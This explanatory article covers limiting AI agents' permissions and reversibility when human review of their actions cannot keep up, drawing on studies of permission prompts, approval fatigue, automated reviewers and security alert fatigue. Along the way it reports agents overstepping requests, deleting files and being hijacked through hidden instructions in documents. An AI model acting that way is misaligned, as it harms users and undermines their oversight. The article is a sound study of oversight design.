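# Reduced-authority execution: letting AI agents act with limited reach instead of waiting for human review

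## What is reduced-authority execution, and what problem does it address?

When nobody is sure an AI agent should take an action it has proposed, reduced-authority execution lets the action run immediately, but with fewer permissions or less lasting effect than the agent requested. The system does this instead of blocking the action or holding it for a person to decide. For example, it might move a file to a recoverable folder instead of deleting it, or save an email as a draft instead of sending it. The idea comes from half a century of computer security, but it addresses a newer problem, which is that agents can now propose actions faster than the people responsible for them can read.

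### Agents, tool calls and review queues

A language model by itself only produces text. An AI agent is a language model inside a program that carries out the model's requests, such as reading files or running commands, returns the results to the model, and repeats until the work ends. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) calls this program the harness and each request to run a tool a tool call. Joshi describes the model's reply as "a request, not a decision", and the harness can run the call, change it or drop it.

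An agent can also ask the user before it acts. It sends a permission prompt, a message that describes one proposed action, and waits for the user to approve or reject it. Claude Code, a programming agent, started out this way. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), it could only read by default and needed approval to change a file or run a command, except for a few commands, such as `echo` and `cat`, that an automatic check recognised as safe.

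Escalation means pausing an action and passing the decision to a person. In *Faramesh* (2026), a design for a control layer between agents and the systems they act on, an escalated action stays suspended until a person answers, a time limit runs out or new policy information arrives. These suspended actions make up the review queue.

If agents propose N actions an hour, a rule flags a fraction f of them, and reviewers can judge r an hour, the review backlog grows by fN − r every hour. For example, if ten agents each propose 60 actions an hour and the rule flags a fifth, reviewers receive 120 requests an hour. One reviewer who spends a minute on each clears 60, so after four hours 240 actions are waiting. In practice the backlog levels off sooner, because an agent that is waiting for an answer proposes nothing new, and the shortfall in review capacity then appears as stalled work. *Engineering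 Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends converting rates to expected human cases in this way, because a percentage alone does not define a policy anyone can operate.

A developer working with one agent faces a smaller version of the same problem. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) note that one request to Claude Code, such as refactoring a login module, can set off dozens of approval prompts, one for each file write, shell command and call to an outside service. The agent stops at each prompt, so no backlog forms, but the developer keeps switching between the agent's work and their own.

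AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud division, warns that reviewing every agent action produces rubber-stamp approvals, while reviewing none leaves the agent's autonomy without bounds. Agents can also stall indefinitely when no reviewer is available. To prevent this, the guidance recommends a time limit with a safe fallback, typically blocking the operation. With that fallback, an overloaded review queue causes actions to be blocked without any reviewer deciding to refuse them. Elsewhere, AWS adds that oversight that ignores risk either creates bottlenecks for routine tasks or lets high-consequence actions through unchecked.

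A reviewer's answer also doesn't always reflect much judgment. People approve nearly all the prompts they see, and *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that escalation is ineffective when the person lacks the context, time or expertise to decide.

### Four responses to one doubtful action

Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a software project, and the agent finds a folder called `exports_old`. No file in the project mentions the folder and nobody has touched it for eight months, so it looks like junk, but it might hold the only copy of a customer's data. The agent proposes to delete it, and the system can respond in four ways.

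| Response | What happens to the folder | If it was junk | If someone needed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the action freely | The agent deletes it | The task finishes at once | The data are gone |
| Block the action | It stays in place | The clutter remains | Nothing is lost |
| Escalate the action | It stays until a person answers | The task finishes after a wait and one review | Nothing is lost, provided the reviewer looks inside |
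| Run it with less authority | The system moves it to a holding area that the agent cannot empty | The task finishes at once; the disk space comes back when the copy expires | Someone restores it, provided they notice before the copy expires |

The agent can move the folder without knowing whether it matters. If it guesses wrong, the folder only has to be restored. If a person does have to decide later, they will have better evidence than a reviewer would have had at the start, because the project's tests will have run without the folder. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) describes a trade-off in which reversibility reduces the downside of acting, while repeated confirmation increases the downside of asking. An agent with low confidence can assist or ask, rather than only act or do nothing.

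In the folder example, the holding area has to be outside the agent's reach, or the agent may tidy that too. Even then, a nightly job that reads the folder will fail until someone moves the folder back, and colleagues will find it missing if the project is on a shared drive. These are examples of residual harm, which is harm that remains possible after the system has limited an action.

The method is also limited to what the system controls. *Parallax* (2026), a design that saves a system's state before any destructive action so that the state can be restored afterwards, makes this limit explicit. It can restore files but may be unable to recall a sent email or a published message, so its policies should require human approval for irreversible actions on the outside world.

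Software practitioners already weigh actions in roughly this way. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), participants considered whether a request made sense in context and how easily they could reverse its effects. Several were less comfortable granting write permission than read permission, and one described an agent in a confined environment that asked to delete the C drive. GitHub similarly limits its coding agent, which can push changes to a dedicated branch but not directly to the default one. Some participants would still not let an agent perform such operations on its own, so being able to undo a change is not enough for everyone.

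### What counts as reduced authority

If an agent proposes an action that would run with a set of permissions K and have a set of irreversible effects E, reduced-authority execution means that, when the action is in doubt, the system runs it without waiting for a person but limits it to permissions K′ ⊆ K and irreversible effects E′ ⊆ E. At least one of these sets must be strictly smaller than the original. The limit has to come from outside the model. An instruction to be careful does not count, because the model's output is what is in doubt.

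The closest published counterpart to reduced-authority execution is in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026), which defines six ways to interrupt an agent. Narrow removes some of the agent's capabilities and lets it proceed, and every later check uses the smaller set. Tallam's example is a tool whose default access is broader than the current step requires. Narrow covers the permissions half of the definition, and Modify covers the effects half by rewriting an action before it runs, such as changing a deletion to a move. Pause, Escalate and Defer all hold the action back, and Rollback reverses what has already happened.

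Tallam objects that existing authorization software can only allow or deny an action, and cannot allow it with reduced authority. Tallam's broader scheme includes allow-or-deny systems as a special case with one checkpoint and two possible outcomes. This part of the argument is convincing. Tallam also claims that six interruptions are enough for every policy decision, but supports this with a structural argument rather than a formal proof, and tested the policy engine without a live agent. The work provides terms for describing reduced authority, but no evidence of how often reducing it helps.

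Other designs differ on whether they include a middle response. *Faramesh* permits, defers or denies. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), a paper on robots, adds an outcome that keeps an action within safer bounds, such as a limit on force or speed, so the robot can proceed without a new plan. In *AIRGuard*, Qin, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) built a guard that chooses among seven responses: allow, audit, ask, inspect, sandbox, quarantine and block. They wanted to avoid treating all uncertainty as either harmless or fatal.

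*AIRGuard* also has a rule that any such system probably needs, which is that neither a low risk estimate nor containment can authorise an action that the user's task or policy did not cover. On AgentTrap, a benchmark with 91 malicious and 50 harmless tasks, the guard cut the share of successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 36.3% to 5.5%. This result is for the whole guard and doesn't show how much the sandbox and quarantine responses contributed.

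Reduced-authority execution differs from a standing restriction, which applies to every action whether or not anyone doubts it. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a standing restriction on a scientific computing platform. Agents there edit files in the user's workflow and data directories without a prompt, but must ask before writing anywhere else in the home directory, because an unprompted write to an agent's own configuration could change its permissions. Whether an agent must ask depends on the file's location, regardless of any doubt about the particular edit.

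A sandbox is an enforced boundary on the files, networks and programs that an agent's commands can reach. It is also a standing restriction, but in practice it can work as a form of reduced authority. In Claude Code, for example, a command that would once have triggered a permission prompt can run immediately inside the sandbox Anthropic added, with less access than the user's own account has. The user hears about the command only if it tries to reach something outside the sandbox. That attempt is a new doubtful action, and the system again has four ways to respond.

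Reduced authority lets an agent do part of a task that a refusal would leave untouched, though how much depends on the case. If an agent has to notify a customer but may only save a draft, the customer hears nothing until a person reads the draft and sends it, so the review still happens, only later. If the agent moves a folder to a holding area instead of deleting it, nobody has to look at the folder unless something turns out to be missing. Both limits reduce the agent's authority, but only the second reliably reduces the number of actions waiting for human review.

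Reduced authority limits what an agent's actions can do before a person reviews them, which after-the-fact review alone does not. For example, a company that lets an agent delete files freely and reads the log every Friday has late review, but the agent still has full authority. The two work well together because a late review is much more useful when someone can still repair the damage.

### From least privilege to undo

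Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), set out eight principles for designing secure systems. Under the principle of least privilege, every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error, which applies to a mistaken agent as well as a malicious one. Under another principle, fail-safe defaults, a system denies access unless it has been explicitly granted. A mistake in such a system tends to block a legitimate request, which somebody soon notices, whereas a mistake in a system that lists exclusions tends to allow access that should have been blocked, which may go unnoticed.

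The same paper describes early versions of the alternatives to reduced authority. Its glossary includes the "prescript", a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, which creates an opportunity for human judgment. This fairly describes a permission prompt. The paper also considers recording break-ins instead of preventing them, and compares this to putting an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can get in, but the next legitimate user will see the damage. The paper notes that computer systems rarely relied on this approach because a clever attacker can erase the traces.

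Least privilege assumes that someone can state what a job requires, which is often impossible before an agent starts work. Wang and colleagues point out that new sub-goals emerge during a task and the agent has to replan, so no user can list every permission in advance. Qin and colleagues respond by applying least privilege to each action when the agent proposes it, and reduced-authority execution does the same.

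The idea reached language-model agents early. People were checking model-written code before it ran, but code is hard to read. In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued that checking the result afterwards is often easier, just as tasting a cake tells you more than reading the recipe, though they conceded that one might prefer to check the process for an audit report. Because running code before checking it is risky, they added two safeguards, undo and damage confinement.

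Their system undid each kind of action differently. For files, it kept versions with Git, the standard tool for tracking code changes. For databases, it could hold a transaction open until the user accepted it. For web services, it looked up a reverse call, such as deleting a Slack message the agent had just posted, and if none was on record, it asked the language model to write one. A reverse call written by the model was not guaranteed to work. The system recorded whether it had worked, and their stated philosophy was to let the model be wrong at most once. For deleting an email, where the mail provider might offer no undo, they suggested keeping a local copy first, which is similar to the folder example.

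Damage confinement was for actions that cannot be undone, such as sending an email. A user might let an assistant read mail but not send it. The prototype also matched words in the user's request to services, so a request about Slack would unlock the Slack credentials but not the bank's. Patil and colleagues also explained that isolation alone was not enough, because users sometimes want real changes to their own machines, and a sealed environment cannot show that the outcome is what the user meant.

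*GoEX* included both parts of reduced-authority execution, making the effects of agents' actions less lasting and giving agents fewer permissions. It proposed these limits for agents' actions in general, not just doubtful ones. It presented a design with a working prototype and argued that this design would make checking easier, but it did not measure reviewers' time.

### What deployed agents offer

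By April 2026, many agent products both let users limit an agent's reach and asked for their approval. Wang and colleagues examined 21 deployed systems, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Devin. They found that 16 let users configure the agent's scope, meaning the tools, files, networks or environments it can touch, and 15 asked for approval at run time, so at least ten did both.

The counts come from public documentation, engineering blogs, system cards and incident reports, so they cover which features existed but not how many people turned them on. They also don't measure reduced-authority execution itself, because a configurable scope is usually a standing restriction. The closest match is a smaller group of systems, including Codex and GitHub Copilot's agent mode, that run actions inside a sandbox automatically and interrupt the user only when an action would cross its boundary.

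In most of the systems, the agent's permissions could expand during a session but not shrink. Each click on "always allow" lets the agent do more without asking, and few of the products show users how much they have allowed. The quickest way for a user tired of prompts to see fewer of them is therefore to give the agent more authority.

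## How carefully do people review the actions agents ask them to approve?

A user who turns off permission prompts loses the protection they gave, which depends on the catch rate, the share of harmful actions that people stop when prompted. In a trial with 1,053 testers who were busy with programming tasks, the catch rate was about one in seven. Smaller studies found much higher rates when participants only had to review actions. Rates were higher still when the prompt gave more background, but people then took about twice as long over each request.

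### A trial with 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic began making an automated reviewer the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team subscriptions. The reviewer is a separate model that approves or blocks actions in place of the user. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the change, describes a trial comparing this reviewer with people.

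Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study and answered permission prompts. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its real text, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

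Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). It stopped 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only 6 that it had allowed. So both stopped 137 commands, and both let 110 through. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943, six more than the automated reviewer alone.

The testers also got worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. The automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as prompts pile up. Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, though, because testers let through about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. Anthropic also doesn't report how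 many testers were in each group or how it chose when the dangerous prompt would appear. If the timing was not random, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

With 1,053 testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points either way. Two larger concerns are that Anthropic commissioned the trial to support a change to its own product and that the testers were not working on their own code. They had nothing to lose if a command deleted the code, and people may check more carefully when a command could wipe their own laptop.

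Research on browser warnings gives some idea of how much this could matter. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reviews laboratory studies of the warnings that browsers show when they can't verify a website's identity. In one study with 57 participants, 53% of the whole group clicked through such a warning on a bank's website, but only 36% of those using their own login details did. Adding the same 17 points to the testers' catch rate would raise it to about 31%, so they would still miss most of the dangerous commands. This is only a rough guide, because browser warnings differ from permission prompts. The testers could also have been more careful than ordinary users, because they knew they were being evaluated.

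Anthropic doesn't report what share of harmless actions each reviewer blocked in the trial. A reviewer that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands, so the catch rates can't show which reviewer was better overall. The trial also used only clearly dangerous commands, so it provides no evidence on commands that are harmful in one project and routine in another, where a person who knows the project might have an advantage.

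It is also not quite clear who the testers were. Anthropic calls them professional testers in its text but developers in its chart caption. The difference matters because someone who can't read a shell command has little chance of spotting a dangerous one. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes the caption and accepts the main result in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as the announcement. Willison agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour, but points out that the automated reviewer missed 11% of the commands, and would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

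Anthropic also has some evidence from people working on real projects. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. The figures cover only flagged sessions, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the difference suggests that the testers' poor performance wasn't purely a result of working on somebody else's code.

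None of this shows that a careful person is worse than the automated reviewer. Anthropic conceded in an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action by hand. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

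Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, and takes this as a sign that many of them approve by reflex. The earlier post put the figure at 93%. Neither figure is strong evidence of carelessness by itself, because most of what an agent proposes is harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of it.

Suppose a fraction h of prompts are harmful, reviewers catch a fraction c of those, and they wrongly reject a fraction b of the harmless ones. The approval rate is then

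A = (1 − h)(1 − b) + h(1 − c).

Suppose one prompt in a thousand is harmful and reviewers reject 2.9% of the harmless ones. The approval rate is then 97.0% if they catch every harmful prompt and 97.1% if they catch none, because harmful prompts are such a small part of the total. Measuring the catch rate requires knowing which prompts were harmful, which was possible in the trial because the harmful prompts were planted.

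Anthropic supports its reading by pointing out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This shows that the same product can prompt users to object more often. However, users have more reasons to reject a plan. Even if nothing in it is dangerous, they may prefer another approach or realise that they described the task badly.

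Plans are also easier to judge. Wang and colleagues reviewed approval designs and found that the most informative displays are used for plans and file edits, where the user sees an outline or a before-and-after comparison. Most approval prompts in deployed products show a raw command on a single line, which is the least informative display. If users reject few commands, that may be partly because they can learn so little from the prompt.

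Users' settings are clearer evidence that many don't want to review each command. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands, which lets matching commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow a program such as Python to run with any input, which is almost as broad because a Python script can do nearly anything the user can. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all active users, which would mean that almost everyone with a rule has one that lets nearly everything through, or only of users with a rule, which would mean that about half do.

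Other users turn off some or all of the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The 97% therefore covers only the prompts that remain after many users have removed a large share of them. These users aren't necessarily reckless, since some may be working inside a sandbox or on a disposable machine.

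*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents misusing files and found that the way users reviewed actions had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 cases, some of which are also among the 80, the user had approved a prompt that showed the command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Reading the prompt more carefully wouldn't help, because it doesn't show that code.

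### Checking the code but not the actions

Developers who approve commands quickly may still be careful about their work in general. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They asked how carefully the developers reviewed the code an agent wrote, and how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review, including running destructive commands, reading secret files and contacting outside services.

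About half of the developers carefully reviewed most or all of the code. Of these, 61% (64 of 105) often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers (65 of 97). The difference could be due to chance, although the sample is too small to rule out a moderate effect. A manager who knows that a developer reviews code carefully can therefore infer little about whether that developer also checks the agent's actions as it works. An agent that reads a password file and sends its contents elsewhere may leave no trace in the code the developer later reviews.

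Developers who knew about the risks didn't review actions more closely either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how long and how often people had used agents. They suggest that some developers may have shifted their attention from approving actions to watching the agent work. The survey can't establish whether this happened, or whether developers heard of the problems before they got into the habit of approving actions without close review.

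Two other patterns matter more for the design of permission systems. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, and they didn't add safeguards to compensate. Developers who inspected diffs, which show what changed in a file, were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without close review. Diffs may help by giving reviewers something definite to check, but people who inspect them may also just be more careful.

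Respondents reported their habits, not whether those habits led to mistakes. Approving a familiar, low-risk action without a close look can be reasonable, and Wu and colleagues didn't ask whether respondents had rules that approved some actions in advance. They also discarded about two-thirds of the 583 submissions, many because the respondent had finished suspiciously quickly.

*Let the Agent Do It?* reports another survey, which asked 107 practitioners about permission requests. Just under half (47.7%) believed that they read the requests carefully, a third skimmed them and a fifth approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. Many said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges (76.6%) and at requests they didn't expect (63.6%).

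Rationing attention in this way makes sense if people can recognise the requests that deserve it. The dangerous command in Anthropic's trial should have been both risky and unexpected, but most testers approved it. This suggests that a stated intention to look harder at risky requests is weak evidence that someone will notice one. The testers were different people in a different setting, though, so the trial doesn't show that the practitioners were wrong about themselves.

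Some practitioners interviewed for the same study also paid less attention when the agent was working inside a sandbox. This is reasonable for actions the sandbox contains. It becomes a problem if they review boundary requests, in which the agent asks to do something its limits forbid, with as little attention.

### Watching instead of approving

People who stop approving each action may still supervise the agent by interrupting it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working to when it stops.

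Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action before it happens, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This fits the data, but part of the rise in interruptions probably comes from users seeing fewer prompts, since a user who gets a prompt at every step can reject the step there and has less need to interrupt. The comparison is also between groups with different amounts of experience, and people who reach 750 sessions within a few months may have been unusually willing to delegate from the start.

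Users' interruptions are valuable mostly because they keep the work on course, so more interruptions don't necessarily mean that users catch more harmful actions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Similarly, in the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they intervened when the agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, but only 34% said they did so when it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

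Watching also requires the user to be present. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which is easy to follow, but about one turn in a thousand ran for more than 45 minutes. An interruption, like any late review, usually comes after the agent has already acted.

In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by Anthropic's business customers and other developers, only 0.8% appeared irreversible (sending an email to a customer, for example). Claude judged each call separately, without seeing the rest of the session or what the customer's systems did next. An action that looks reversible in isolation may not be reversible in practice if nobody notices it for a month. Still, the figure suggests that supervising agents by interrupting them can work for a large share of what they do, provided that somebody has set up a way to undo their actions.

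Developers seem to want agents with limited reach. When Wu and colleagues asked what would make them grant agents more autonomy, 34% of the responses mentioned limits on what the agent can do and 19% mentioned ways to contain or undo mistakes, though more (66%) mentioned reliability.

### Would better prompts solve the problem?

If people approve dangerous commands because the prompt tells them too little, designers could improve the prompt. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested this with 80 volunteers in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces to decide on 12 requests, six harmless and six that broke a restriction the user had set. Many of the unsafe requests were unsafe only because of earlier steps. For example, an agent asks to send a file to an approved recipient after filling the file with data the user wanted to keep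 private.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original restriction and a full log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around a statement of the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

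Reviewers who saw the consequence statement approved fewer than half as many unsafe requests as those who saw the short description. Showing the full log, without rearranging the facts, achieved 22.5 of the 30.8 percentage points of improvement. After adjusting for other differences, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the consequence statement cut unsafe approvals by 7.9 points more than the full log did, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The consequence statement may be no better than the log at preventing unsafe approvals, although reviewers were probably a little faster with it.

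The median decision took twice as long with the consequence statement as with the short description (33.2 seconds instead of 16.3), and participants found the work considerably more demanding. In the earlier example, ten agents send one reviewer 120 requests an hour. Reviewing them would take about 33 minutes at 16.3 seconds each but about 66 minutes at 33.2 seconds each, so the reviewer would fall behind.

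The extra reviewing time is harder to justify when harmful requests are rare. If one request in a thousand is harmful and the catch rates from the study hold, reviewing a thousand requests with the better interface takes about 4.7 more hours and stops about 0.3 more harmful actions, or roughly 15 extra hours for each additional harmful action stopped. That may be worthwhile for a bank transfer or a change to a live database, but few people would accept it for every shell command.

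The catch rates probably wouldn't hold in ordinary use, either. Even with the short description, participants in this study stopped 45% of unsafe requests, more than three times the share in Anthropic's trial. Reviewing was their only task and half of the requests were unsafe, so they had good reason to stay alert. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare. Their study can't show how much of the improvement would remain after a long day of harmless requests.

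A study of people without software backgrounds found a similarly high catch rate under similar conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 participants supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve or block each action individually blocked 59.6% of this overreach. Some of what they allowed was mild, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, and they may have wanted it.

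Yan also tested whether fewer prompts would help. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four kinds of action (spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data). Prompts fell from 18 to about 11 per person. But this group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the group asked about every action, and didn't reliably save time once Yan included the time spent setting the rules.

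The rules decided few requests in advance because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 they set. When prompted, they approved two-thirds of the overreaching requests. Yan cautions that this rate isn't directly comparable with the other groups' rates, because each person's rules determined which prompts that person saw. Some members of the group also joined later, without random assignment. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that people who see fewer prompts will review the remaining ones more strictly.

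A clearer prompt also has to be accurate, which is difficult if the agent supplies the description. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks with agents that an attacker had turned against them, for example through a hidden note in a job applicant's CV. Only 8.6% of participants noticed that anything was wrong. Most of the tasks tested whether people would notice deception rather than whether they would reject a permission prompt, so the figure isn't a catch rate for approvals. But it shows why reviewers shouldn't have to rely on the agent's own account. Hossain and colleagues avoided this by taking the facts in their interface from a separate recorder that tracked the agent's actions.

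Li and colleagues found that warnings worked best when they interrupted the task and were easy to check. Browser warnings already interrupt people, and Akhawe and Felt's analysis of more than 25 million of them in Chrome and Firefox shows that security messages can work at scale. Users clicked through only 9% to 23% of malware and phishing warnings, which were almost always right. For website security certificate warnings, which are often false alarms, the figure was 33% in Firefox and 70% in Chrome. People also paid less attention to warnings they saw more often.

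*Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) describes a later redesign of Chrome's certificate warning, which used plain language, made the safe choice a bright blue button and hid the option to continue behind a link. The share of warnings that users obeyed rose from 37% to 62%, but most people still didn't understand what the warning meant. The new design worked mainly by steering them towards the safe choice. A browser can do this because leaving a website is usually only a minor inconvenience. Most agent permission prompts concern harmless steps in a task that the user asked for, so a design that steered people towards refusing would mostly stop useful work.

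## What do security analysts and doctors do when alerts outnumber their attention?

Security analysts and doctors had more warnings than they could properly consider long before AI agents began asking for approval. They ignore or override most of these warnings, often rightly, because most need no action. But they sometimes also dismiss a real attack or a dangerous prescription. People in both fields use the term "alert fatigue" for the decline in attention to warnings that are frequent and mostly false. Security teams have also long used quarantine, a form of reduced authority that isolates a suspicious file or computer before anyone has decided whether it is dangerous.

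### Why an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms

Even a very accurate detector can raise almost only false alarms if what it looks for is rare. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), worked this out for an imaginary computer installation with a couple of dozen users. Its machines log a million records a day. Two intrusions occur daily, each leaving traces in ten records, so 20 of the million records belong to an attack.

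Suppose a detector flags 99% of those 20 records and wrongly flags 1% of the others, which is the accuracy of a medical test that Axelsson uses to introduce the problem. It raises about 20 true alerts (0.99 × 20) and about 10,000 false ones (0.01 × 999,980). Only about 0.2% of the alerts are real. In general, if a fraction p of events are attacks, and the detector flags a fraction d of attacks and a fraction q of harmless events, then

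share of alerts that are real = pd / (pd + (1 − p)q).

Most people guess a much higher share because they think about the detector's accuracy and forget how rare attacks are, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

When attacks are this rare, the false alarm rate q matters far more than the detection rate d. A detector that caught every attack would add one more true alert every five days and remove none of the 10,000 false ones. For half of the alerts to be real, q would have to fall from 1% to about 0.002%. Axelsson calculates that if q were 0.001%, two-thirds of a perfect detector's alerts would be real, and 58% would still be real if the detector caught only 70% of intrusions.

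The same arithmetic applies to a rule for choosing which agent actions need approval. If one action in a thousand is harmful and the rule flags a fifth of all actions, more than 99% of the requests the reviewer sees are harmless, even if the rule flags every harmful action.

Axelsson expected people to stop caring about alerts well before that point. If the million records are grouped into 100,000 events, a false alarm rate of one in a thousand produces 100 false alarms a day and two real ones, which one person could in principle investigate. Axelsson thought that person would ignore them anyway, having learned that 98% of alarms were false. Axelsson based this judgement on research in power stations, paper mills and other industrial plants, because nobody had yet run such experiments on computer security staff.

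### What analysts do with the alerts

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks. Detection tools raise alerts, and analysts decide which ones to investigate. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs, most of them in the UK. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools often raised false alarms and 2 disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts from most intrusion detectors overwhelming, and 4 did not.

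The 99% in the title is one analyst's estimate. One survey respondent said about one investigated alert in 100 was a real threat, and another put it at 50 in 200. The estimates differ partly because people count different things as false. The interviewees distinguished false alarms, where nothing relevant had happened, from what one of them called benign triggers, where the tool had correctly detected what it was built to detect but there was a legitimate reason for it. For example, a rule that detects outdated versions of Java will keep firing at a company that knowingly runs old software. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of the 99% were benign triggers.

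Analysts can't simply turn such rules off, because a rule that raises false alarms may also detect real attacks. For example, attackers use the database command "drop table" to destroy data, so one detector looked for those words in network traffic. One customer sold furniture, apparently including a folding table called a "drop table", and each sale set off the alarm. Disabling the rule would have removed a warning of real attacks, so an analyst had to know what the customer sold to dismiss the alarm safely.

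Analysts often lack the local knowledge they need to interpret an alert. One SOC investigated a surge in unfamiliar network traffic and eventually learned that someone in the organisation had installed a new security tool without telling them. Another was misled when a customer's network went quiet every Friday because its staff did not work that day. Companies that monitor other organisations' networks may also be given only some of the customer's records.

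When analysts can't tell whether an alert matters, some pass it on. One interviewee said analysts at monitoring companies report a lot because they are afraid of not reporting something. This protects the analyst but leaves the customer with more alerts to judge. Analysts also give more attention to alarms from tools they trust, especially tools that combine several sources of evidence or that they designed themselves. They have little respect for an alarm with a one-sentence description and no explanation of why it fired.

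Under sustained pressure, people take more shortcuts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reports that analysts suppress whole categories of alerts, skim the queue by severity and rely too heavily on the severity scores their tools assign. A capable attacker can exploit this by triggering only alerts that the team has suppressed or that its tools score as minor.

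The survey also distinguishes alerts that analysts never investigate from alerts they misjudge. Ndichu and colleagues define an uninvestigated rate for the first and measure the second by how far an analyst's accuracy falls during a shift. Hiring more analysts reduces the number of unread alerts, but it does less for accuracy if each analyst still spends the day looking at harmless alerts.

In the best-known failure, people did see the alert. In 2013, attackers stole customers' card data from the American retailer Target. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that a malware detector Target had recently bought raised an alarm, and a security team in Bangalore passed it to colleagues in Minneapolis, who took no action. The detector could have deleted the malicious file automatically, but Target's security staff had turned that feature off, so the decision relied on human judgement.

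### How many real attacks do analysts miss?

Many published figures on missed alerts come from surveys by companies that sell security products. Chuvakin's *Anton's Alert Fatigue* (2024), a Security Boulevard post by a security industry veteran, collects several of them, notes that they vary widely and warns that some are bad. According to one survey, teams receive 3,832 alerts a day and ignore 62%. Another found that analysts can't deal with 67% of their alerts and that 83% are false. In a third, 55% of teams said they had missed critical alerts, often daily or weekly.

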